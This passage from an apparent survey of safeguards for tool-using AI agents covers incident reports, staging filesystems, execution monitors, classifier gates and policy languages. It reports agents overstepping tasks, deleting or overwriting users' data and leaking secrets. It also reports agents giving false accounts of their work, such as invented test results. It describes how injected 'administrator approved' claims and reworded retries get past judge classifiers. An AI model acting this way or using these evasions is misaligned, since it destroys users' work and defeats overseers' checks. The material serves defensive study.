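Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the auxiliary goals. If the disk example had 1,000 auxiliary goals and only one needed `paper.tex`, the average penalty for deleting it would fall from 5 to 0.01, and the agent would delete it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. That would probably help, but it brings back part of the work of specifying what matters, which the method was meant to avoid. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents. It replaces the learned values with scores from other models or simple checks, and penalises an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default.

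### What coding agents have damaged

Zhong and colleagues found no guardrail in coding harnesses that measures disruption. Their 290 public reports describe what users of coding agents lost.

The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Of these, 205 are bug reports on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To classify the reports, they labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

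Among the incidents and attacks, overwriting was the most common kind of damage (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). The tape constraint of 1994 does not prevent overwriting. It protects the fact that `paper.tex` is a file, which remains true if an agent replaces the contents with a placeholder or cuts the file to zero bytes. A penalty based only on the state of the disk would not cover a leaked password, because every file is still there afterwards.

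In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, into system files, personal files or stored credentials. Where the reports show how the agent reacted, it continued without acknowledging the harm in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Nobody could recover 40% of the losses; everything was gone in 23% of cases, and some of the work survived in 17%. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair.

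Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model, the harness and the user, and often to more than one of them.

| Source of the failure | Reports | Frequent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Pursuing the wrong goal (76); going beyond the task (50); following an attacker's text (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Fixed policies too loose or too strict for the task (130); shell commands that get round policies on built-in tools (77) |
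| User | 105 | Approving everything automatically (80); approval prompts that do not show the effect (31) |

One agent went beyond its task by deleting all of a project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created. In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clear some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The high count for harnesses does not show that they are worse than models, because the collection includes flaws that nobody had yet triggered, and a gap in a filter is a flaw even if no model ever exploits it.

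On 25 April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account of an AI agent deleting three months of customer data in 9 seconds. The incident received wide attention. Crane blamed Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while online commenters blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, describes what appears to be the same case and says that the loss was temporary.

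In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged. At the reported rate, a developer who took ten seconds to notice and stop the agent would have lost over 4,600 files.

### Requests for a tidy result

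Public reports cannot show how easily an ordinary request leads to damage, because people don't file reports when things go well. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for ordinary requests that lead to damage. They studied agents that operate a whole desktop through its screen, and excluded attacks of any kind.

The researchers began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and reworded the request slightly to make them more likely, which produced 361 starting points. An agent then carried out the reworded request on a real desktop, and another model judged the result. If no harm occurred, a model revised the wording and the agent tried again, up to ten times. Other models rejected any wording that asked for the harm or that no real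 user would plausibly write. In one example, a request to set up an account with limited rights led the agent to turn on password login for the entire machine.

When GPT-5 revised the requests, Claude 4.5 Haiku caused harm from 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. The more capable Claude 4.5 Opus, tested on a sample of 120, caused harm from 85.0% and 86.7% respectively. The rates for OpenAI's Operator fell between those of the two Claude models on both kinds of task. For Haiku and Operator, these figures cover only tasks that had produced no harm in five runs with the original wording.

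These are success rates for a determined search, so they are a poor guide to how often a typical request goes wrong. The automatic judge also overcounted harm. When three researchers checked runs it had marked as harmful, they agreed with it in 79.5% of cases. On the starting points that had gone worst with Haiku, the judge found harm from Opus in 93% of the operating-system cases, and the human check confirmed 57%. Still, the requests also caused harm with agents they had not been tuned for. Jones and colleagues gave 117 human-verified requests to seven other agents, three times each, and 35% to 54% of the requests caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

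Jones and colleagues grouped the requests that had led agents to cause damage by wording, and found that one recurring trigger was a vague request to clean up, which led agents to delete far too much. A user who asks for a tidy folder describes the result but leaves the agent to decide which files are clutter. Weld and Etzioni's planner gave tidiness the lowest priority, but here tidiness is what the user asks for, and a language-model agent has no `dont-disturb` constraint to override it. Jones and colleagues conclude that leading agents do not reliably fall back on principles such as preserving data when the request does not state them.

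### Tools with declared effects

An agent might be more careful if its tools declared what they change. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool declares one of four effects. A *pure* tool only computes, a *read* tool looks at data, a *write* tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a *destructive* tool makes a change that can't be undone. The distinction between write and destructive depends on the consequences, so sending an email is destructive because the recipients will have read it. Each tool also lists the data it reads and writes. These declarations form a coarse action model, and a program can replay an agent's calls against them to check whether the agent asked before every destructive step.

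The untrained model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without the user's confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on correct examples, it made none and completed 99% of the tasks, up from 53%. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the agents in an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. The versions trained on the two main datasets made 37 and 24, though they finished more of the tasks.

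The trained models had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, but not before irreversible actions in general. During training they had seen each tool's name and description but not its declared effect. When Kovalenko and Redchych added the effects to the descriptions and varied the tools' names, the number of unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls before training and 45, 6 and 39 after it. The experiment did not test larger models, which may generalise better. A shell is hard to label because it is a single tool that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. The only safe label is "destructive", but an agent that asked before every command would soon wear its user out.

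### Staging, undo and the conjecture of 1994

Weld and Etzioni supposed that most software actions are reversible. The recovery figures from the 290 reports do not refute this, because people report the commands that went wrong, not the thousands that did no harm. But an agent can do a great deal of damage even if the conjecture is true. If one action in a thousand is irreversible, and each action carries the same independent risk, a session of 500 actions has a probability of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, of including at least one irreversible action.

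Whether someone can reverse an action also depends on what the system keeps. Deleting a file from an ordinary disk is final unless an old copy exists, in which case it is easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps such copies. It sits between the agent and the real disk and holds back every change until the user accepts it. The name comes from "YOLO" ("you only live once"), which is what users call the mode in which an agent runs without asking.

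If an agent runs `rm -r old_drafts` on YoloFS, the filesystem marks the folder as deleted and hides it from the agent, but leaves the real folder alone. If the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies it to a holding area and changes the copy. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent cannot commit anything itself. Because reading a secret cannot be undone, YoloFS can also pause an agent that tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user first.

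To test it, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For instance, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. In some tasks the harmful step was in a readable script, and in others it was inside a compiled program. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the earlier snapshot in 8, without being told to look for trouble. In the other 3 it accepted the changes as part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The original was still on the real disk, but it would have survived only if the user had spotted the deletion in the final review.

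The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. A large build may change thousands of files, and both the agent and the user could easily miss an unexpected deletion among them. YoloFS had little downside in routine work. In 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it had to interrupt the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

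Staging requires much less foresight than an impact penalty. The command runs and the filesystem lists the results, so nobody has to predict what the command will do, choose a set of goals or imagine what would have happened otherwise. Unlike the 1994 planner, YoloFS also detects file changes made by a program nobody has read. The agent and the user still have to judge which changes are harmful.

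Staging works poorly when an agent is trying to free space on a full disk. The real files stay in place until the user commits the changes, so deleting them frees no space in the meantime, and an agent that checks its progress may conclude that it has to delete more. Staging also covers only files on the developer's computer. It could not have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database, because the command went to another company's server, and it cannot hold back an email to a customer.

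## Monitors that block actions, and what they can enforce

A monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs can hold back an email to a customer, which YoloFS could not do. Soteria's monitor held back airline cancellations this way. An execution monitor uses only the trace so far and the next action, so it works the same way whether the program is a planner, a virus or a language model. Security researchers have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce with only this information.

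### Monitors that halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that terminate a program when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections are monitors of this kind. Schneider describes the policies they enforce as security automata, which consist of states and the actions that lead from one state to another.

For example, an automaton can express the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a private file. (Schneider's example covers all files.) The automaton has two states, "unread" and "read". It starts in "unread", which allows every action, and moves to "read" when the program reads a private file. The "read" state allows every action except sending a message, and no action leads back to "unread". The monitor halts the program if it attempts an action that the current state does not allow.

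| Next action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a status update | unread | allow | unread |
| Read `salaries.csv` | unread | allow | read |
| List a folder | read | allow | read |
| Send "Report finished" | read | halt | |

The last message contains nothing from the file, but the automaton records only that a read came before it. The owner cares whether information gets out, which depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had held something else. No single trace shows what would have been sent, so a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule instead.

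Schneider proved that a monitor which sees only the trace and can only halt the program enforces nothing beyond safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at some definite point in the trace, after which no continuation can make the trace acceptable again. In symbols, if P is the set of acceptable traces,

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P,

where σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of the trace σ, and τ is any continuation.

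The proof follows from the fact that the monitor observes only one run of the program, so the rule must apply to each run on its own. The monitor has no access to future steps, so it must halt the program as soon as the trace breaks the rule, even if a later step would have corrected the violation. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never halt the program.

Rules that require something to happen eventually fail this test. In Schneider's example, a seller must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but if the seller does nothing, there is no particular step at which the rule has been broken, and halting the seller would hardly help.

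Monitors that block actions also can't enforce some safety properties, such as a fixed limit on how long anyone may wait for a shared resource. Every violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor would have to stop the clock to prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gives exact conditions for when a policy is enforceable. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure by blocking the login, but it can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because it can't stop time from passing. For an agent with tools, the actions a monitor can only observe would include other users' edits and incoming mail. A monitor that blocks tool calls also can't ensure that an agent answers every customer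 within an hour.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. A rule about sending messages holds only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including any deep inside the system. An agent with a shell can send data with `curl`, `git push` or a Python script, and a monitor that misses one of these fails in the same way as a filter that blocks `rm` but misses `unlink`. An agent that can edit its harness's settings may also be able to tamper with the monitor.

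### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed monitors called edit automata, which can also suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions of their own. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a program that already obeys the rule runs as it would without the monitor.

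A rule might require every session that takes an action to eventually write an audit record. This is not a safety property, since a session without a record can always add one later. To enforce the rule, a halting monitor would have to stop every session at its first action. An edit automaton instead suppresses the actions, reports them to the program as done, and carries them all out when the program writes the record. If the program never writes it, none of the actions are carried out, so the session still obeys the rule.

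The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable, so the monitor repeatedly reaches points where it can release the actions it has held. Every safety property qualifies, and so does any rule that divides a run into complete transactions. A rule that the program must eventually close every resource it opens does not qualify if there are two or more resources. A program could open one, open another, close the first, open it again, close the second and so on forever. It would close everything it opened, but something would always be open, so the monitor could never release the actions.

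YoloFS is close to an edit automaton for files, because it holds back writes until the user commits them. Before the commit, a program that reads back a file it has just written still finds the new text, so the write appears to have taken effect.

Other actions are harder to fake. Ligatti and colleagues pointed out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. Ligatti and Reddy later identified a more general problem. Edit automata assume that a program never waits for the result of an action, so even a program that reads a line and prints it lies outside the model. They proposed monitors that must return a result for each action before the next one arrives. These monitors can still change actions and results, for example by removing hidden files from a folder listing or asking the user to confirm a shutdown. Reddy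 (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, showed that these monitors enforce all safety properties and some other rules, but are weaker than edit automata because they can't postpone a decision indefinitely. A language-model agent also waits for results, since the harness returns the result of a tool call before the model chooses the next one.

### Shields

Some systems, such as traffic lights, cannot halt or wait because they must produce an output at every moment. For these systems, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor called a shield, which corrects bad outputs immediately. In its example, a complicated controller runs the lights at a crossing, and the shield ensures that the two roads never have green at the same time, that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that green never passes from one road to the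 other without an interval of red. A shield that always showed red would satisfy all three rules, so the shield must also change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. These programs learn by trying actions, but some actions are too harmful to try even once. The monitor, called a shield, also has to act early enough. If it waits until the last step before a car goes over a cliff, the car can no longer brake, so the shield has to keep the car out of every state from which it can't avoid the fall.

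It finds these states by treating safety as a game. In each round the environment makes a move that a model allows, and then the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. An algorithm computes the set of states from which the system can always win, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in that set.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out each second whether it is open or closed. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it can be reopened, so the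 shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game for this small tank has 602 states.

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. In the second case, the learner may never learn that its choices were unsafe, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. The model has to be finite and may be very coarse, since the tank's shield knows nothing about water temperature or the heater's energy use, but it has to allow for everything that can really happen. If 3 litres flow in during one second, the shield's calculation no longer holds. Researchers have tried to learn the model instead of writing it, most recently in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). (An MDP, or Markov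 decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.)

A shield is feasible for a language-model agent when the relevant part of the world is small enough to model. For example, an agent that rents servers with a minimum term resembles the tank, and a shield could block a new rental when the remaining budget doesn't cover the term. Shell commands are harder to shield because nobody has a finite model of everything they can do.

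### A payment that someone must later confirm

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) brought these results together for agents that call tools. Its monitor, called a gate, decides on each proposed call before the call takes effect. The gate can allow the call, block it or substitute another, but it can't take back a call it has allowed.

Edit automata lose their main advantage when actions are irreversible. Suppose that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. A gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money can't be recovered. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm, so it isn't transparent. Substituting a different action doesn't help, because another payment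 raises the same problem and anything else changes what a compliant agent does. Ray proves that a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can track, which is close to what Schneider had concluded in 2000.

In practice, a company can often reverse the order of steps that the rule requires. "Make no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and Soteria's rule about checking for flown flights before a cancellation has the same form. The drawback is that agents must work in that order, even when the other order would have done no harm. A payment service that lets the agent place a hold and complete the transfer later would also restore the option of waiting.

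Many useful rules fit within the limit. One of Ray's examples caps how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would exceed the cap. With a cap of $500, it allows transfers of $300 and $150 to the same person, blocks a further $100, and would still allow $50. Another rule forbids sending anything after the user has revoked access, which the gate can enforce by storing a single yes-or-no variable.

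Ray also asked whether a program can check such rules before anyone uses them, for instance to find out whether a rule could ever block anything. A program can do this if the rules compare totals that only increase with fixed limits. No program can do it for every rule if rules may use two counters that can also decrease and may test whether they have reached zero, because such rules can imitate any computer program.

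### Rules that need a judge

The assistant in Ray's example must also never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The gate can easily check the list, but detecting personal data in a text is harder. Pattern matching can find a phone number but will miss "the woman in flat 4 who had the operation last week". The gate therefore needs a judge, usually another language model, to score how likely each proposed call is to break the rule. The gate blocks calls that score above some threshold.

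A judge blocks some calls that obey the rule and misses some that break it. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces the misses but increases the wrongful blocks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that for any given rate of misses, there is a lowest rate of wrongful blocks that any judge using the same information can achieve.

Errors that look small for one call add up over a session. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls, of which 1% are violations, and the judge wrongly blocks 5% of the acceptable calls and misses 10% of the violations. About 198 calls are acceptable, so the judge wrongly blocks about ten of them. It correctly blocks about two, so roughly five out of six interruptions are mistakes. If *q* is the share of violations, β the miss rate and *H* the number of calls, and if the calls are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets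 through is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)^200 ≈ 18%.

To bring this down to 1%, the judge could miss only about one violation in 200.

Anthropic uses a judge of this kind in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, where a classifier decides on tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic wanted it to catch actions like those in its internal incident log, where agents had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

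gu-log (2026) summarises the company's tests from March. The classifier's first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of calls in a sample of 10,000 from real use, and the full pipeline only 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, however, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full pipeline 17%. The table applies these rates to the same imaginary session of 200 calls.

| Judge | Wrongful blocks | Chance of at least one missed violation |
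|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9.9 | 18% |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 16.8 | 12% |
| Claude Code, full pipeline | 0.8 | 29% |

Ordinary coding probably produces far fewer than one violation in 100 calls. At one in 1,000, the full pipeline's 29% falls to 3%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's choice still seems reasonable, because people who face 17 wrongful blocks in a session are likely to turn the guardrail off.

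Better information can lower both error rates at once. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction in text returned by a tool, and such text has no authority to give orders. A judge that sees only the call can't tell them apart, so it gets half the pairs right by guessing. When Ray also supplied the instruction's source, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked 97% of the pairs correctly, but one with 3 billion ranked only 56% correctly.

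### What "certified" means

Ray's subtitle describes a theory of "certified" safety, and he uses "certified" in two senses. For rules about totals, lists and revoked access, it means that the gate never allows a violation as long as the facts it relies on are correct. If the clock is wrong, for example, the daily cap is wrong too. For rules that need a judge, it means only that the average risk stays below a chosen limit.

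To get this weaker kind of certificate, the gate's owner collects *n* examples of violations and has the judge score them. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of a missed violation in a session of *H* calls. The owner multiplies *n* + 1 by δ/*H*, rounds down to a whole number *k*, and uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is zero, the gate blocks everything. For a limit of 10% over 200 calls, δ/*H* is 0.0005, so the owner needs at least 1,999 examples of violations before the gate can allow a single call. The owner can avoid dividing by *H* by calibrating on whole recorded sessions, but those sessions must resemble the ones the agent will encounter in use.

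A gate that blocks every call satisfies the certificate, and this happened in Ray's tests. He had 23 judges score 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks. With a limit of 5% for a single decision, every judge blocked everything, because calibration used only half of the 35 violations, which was too few. With a limit of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the acceptable requests. The judges saw only the instructions, without the earlier messages and tool results that a judge in a harness could read. Ray notes that this context might help or hurt a judge that keeps the same prompt.

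The certificate also assumes that violations in use resemble the examples, and an attacker will try to make them different. Ray added a short claim to the attackers' goals that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed fewer violations, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The added claim doesn't affect the daily cap, because the counter doesn't use the text as input.

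Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit applies only on average, across possible sets of examples and many sessions. It does not guarantee anything about a particular session, or that the rule describes what its owner wanted.

### How an agent responds to a block

Schneider's monitor terminated the program, but a modern harness usually reports the refusal to the model and lets it continue. The model can then propose another action, such as sending a reworded version of a blocked email. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one of seven attempts gets through is about 52%.

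The owner can't predict how much blocking an agent will need from records of it running without a gate. Ray gives the example of two agents that behave identically until a gate blocks them. After a block, one finishes safely and the other may propose a new violation. Their ungated records and the judge's error rates are the same, but the second agent needs much more blocking.

A gate can block fewer acceptable actions at the same level of risk if it keeps a record of what it has already blocked. In a small mathematical model, Ray let an agent retry once after a block. The retry always looked harmless to the judge, but it was a violation 60% of the time if the original proposal had looked suspicious and 2% of the time if it had not. With the risk held to 5%, a gate with full memory blocked an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per session, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the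 current score and the step number.

Ray also tested gates on a running agent. He gave a small open model 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted attacks, once without a gate and once with each of two judges as the gate.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

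The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the 560 office-workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The milder gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

Blocking may also have caused some attacks to succeed. Ray reran the 389 tasks on which attacks could succeed and compared each task with and without a gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The milder gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes these new attacks as proof that blocking leads the agent to take different actions. Some of them are probably noise, since the number of successful attacks without any gate also changed between the two runs, from 45 to 38. Still, counting only the attacks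 that the milder gate prevented would overstate its benefit, because the net reduction was 7.

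## Writing the rules that agents must follow

A monitor enforces the rules that people write for it. Once researchers kept these rules separate from an agent's code, an administrator could change them while the agent was running, without help from its programmer.

### Permissions and duties in KAoS

A group in Florida built KAoS, a set of services for governing software agents, with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (2003), Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues warned that an agent's unchecked autonomy "has the potential of effecting severe damage" when the agent is buggy or malicious. KAoS therefore applies its policies even to agents that don't cooperate or don't know about them.

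A KAoS policy is either an authorisation, which permits or forbids a type of action, or an obligation, which requires a type of action or waives such a requirement. Each policy also includes a priority number, the time of its last change and the place where KAoS enforces it.

Policies need terms for the things they govern, so KAoS came with a vocabulary of 79 classes (such as actors, groups, places and actions) and 41 properties (such as who performs an action and where a message goes). Developers add terms for their own applications. A group can be a list of members or everything that shares some property, such as all agents running on one machine. In one example, members of a headquarters are forbidden to send unencrypted messages to anyone outside it. KAoS stores this rule as a ban on the class of unencrypted communications whose performer is a member and whose destination is outside the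 headquarters. Administrators build such rules from menus, without having to read the logical language KAoS stores them in.

Programs called guards enforce the policies on the machines where agents run. When a guard receives a policy, it starts an enforcer for the type of action the policy covers. The enforcer intercepts each attempt, describes it in the shared vocabulary, checks it against the policies and then allows or blocks it. Enforcers can keep local copies of the policies, so they keep working if the connection to the central directory fails. A programmer has to write an enforcer for each type of action, and the policy editor offers only actions that have one. This stops administrators from issuing rules that nothing enforces, an easy mistake to make when the rules are sentences in a prompt.

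Obligations are harder to enforce, since blocking actions cannot make an agent act. If an agent must report its status every five minutes, KAoS can only detect a missing report and then, for example, reduce the agent's permissions. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues also describe "enablers", which would query the agent for its status and file the report on its behalf. The version of KAoS that Uszok and colleagues described could represent obligations and detect conflicts between them, but did not yet enforce them.

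### Resolving a conflict between two rules

Policies conflict when one permits what another forbids, when one requires what another waives, or when one requires what another forbids. KAoS resolves conflicts in five steps:

1. It loads the vocabulary and the policies into a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions.
2. It sorts the policies by precedence, using their priority numbers and the times of their last changes. Higher numbers and newer policies come first.
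3. It compares each policy with every policy below it. Two policies conflict if their types contradict each other and some action could fall under both.
4. It removes the weaker policy and puts narrower ones in its place, which together cover everything the old one did except the overlap. If the two have equal precedence, an administrator may have to choose.
5. It gives the new policies the old one's precedence, and keeps a link to the original in case someone later deletes the stronger policy.

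Bradshaw and colleagues take an example from a simulated military coalition that the fictional country of Arabello has just joined. Arabello's first policy forbids its agents to communicate with anyone outside the country's group. A second, higher-priority policy lets Arabello's intelligence agent send coalition members reports about enemy submarines, and a filter blocks all its other reports.

Each policy covers a set of actors *A*, a set of destinations *B* and a set of messages *C*. What remains of the ban P₁ after the permission P₂ takes precedence is

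P₁ \ P₂ = (A₁ \ A₂) × B₁ × C₁ ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₂) × (B₁ \ B₂) × C₁ ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₂) × (B₁ ∩ B₂) × (C₁ \ C₂),

where \ means "except" and ∩ means "in both". Suppose Arabello has ten agents and there are six outside addresses, two of them in the coalition. Suppose also that there are two kinds of message, one that passes the filter and one that doesn't. The original ban covers 10 × 6 × 2 = 120 combinations, and KAoS replaces it with three bans.

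| Who may not send | To whom | Which messages | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine other agents | Anyone outside | All | 9 × 6 × 2 = 108 |
| The intelligence agent | The four addresses outside the coalition | All | 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 |
| The intelligence agent | The two coalition addresses | Those that fail the filter | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The three bans cover 118 combinations without overlapping, and the permission allows the other two. KAoS then shows the result to an administrator for approval. The calculation took a fraction of a second on a computer of the time, but adding a policy to the theorem prover took about ten times as long.

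The procedure produces a consistent set of rules, but the outcome depends on the priority numbers. If an administrator gives a careless permission a higher priority than a sensible ban, KAoS will narrow the ban to allow what the permission allows.

### Current ways to write a rule

Recent systems apply the same idea to tool calls, which are convenient to check because each has a name and labelled arguments. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. Each check is a short function written by a developer or a language model.

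Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a new policy for each task. A rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, so it might allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Because an attacker may have written some of what the agent reads, a logic solver compares each revision with the policy in force. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a revision P′ takes effect automatically only if

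A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A revision that would allow anything new needs approval, from a person or from a setting that the user chose in advance.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into a gate on the agent's tool calls before the agent starts. For example, it turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the booking is in basic economy. A language model matches sentences to tools and conditions, choosing the conditions from a fixed list that people have prepared. The finished gate makes each decision in microseconds without a language model.

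Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Their rules are permits, requirements and forbids, and the monitor allows a call exactly when

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check fails with an error).

A rule's conditions can refer to past events. For example, one rule for a shop requires that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange, and the agent can use each confirmation only once. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. The policies for three customer-service domains came to 45 rules in 583 lines.

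These systems settle conflicts and gaps in different ways.

| System | Who writes the rules | If rules conflict | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAoS | An administrator, from menus | Trims the policy with lower precedence | Allows or blocks, as set for each group |
| AgentSpec | A developer or a model | Runs the responses of all triggered rules | Allows |
| Progent | A model for each task; organisations can add fixed rules | Bans win within a policy; higher-ranked policies win between them | Blocks |
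| NOMOS | A model, once per policy document | Drops both rules from the tool in question | Allows |
| LeanGuard | A model, with human correction | Forbids and unmet requirements win | Blocks |

In LeanGuard, Arabello's permission could never override its ban, so someone would have to write the exception into the ban itself. That takes more work, but it means a carelessly written permission can't allow something the ban forbids. The approach in NOMOS looks riskier because when two rules for a tool contradict each other, neither applies.

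When no rule covers an action, a system can either permit or forbid it by default. Bradshaw and colleagues compared the first default to a democracy and the second to a tyranny. A system also needs a default for when it lacks the information to apply a rule. If an enforcer in KAoS can't tell where a message is going, it treats the message as covered by any ban and not by any permission. LeanGuard also blocks a call when it lacks the data for a check. NOMOS blocks a call when a fact needed to check a precondition is missing, but allows it when the missing fact is needed to check a ban. Its compiler therefore favours using preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

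### What the tests found

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. The agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, without LeanGuard and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when refusals came without a reason. When refusals included the broken rule and how the agent might comply, success was 70.9%, not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%.

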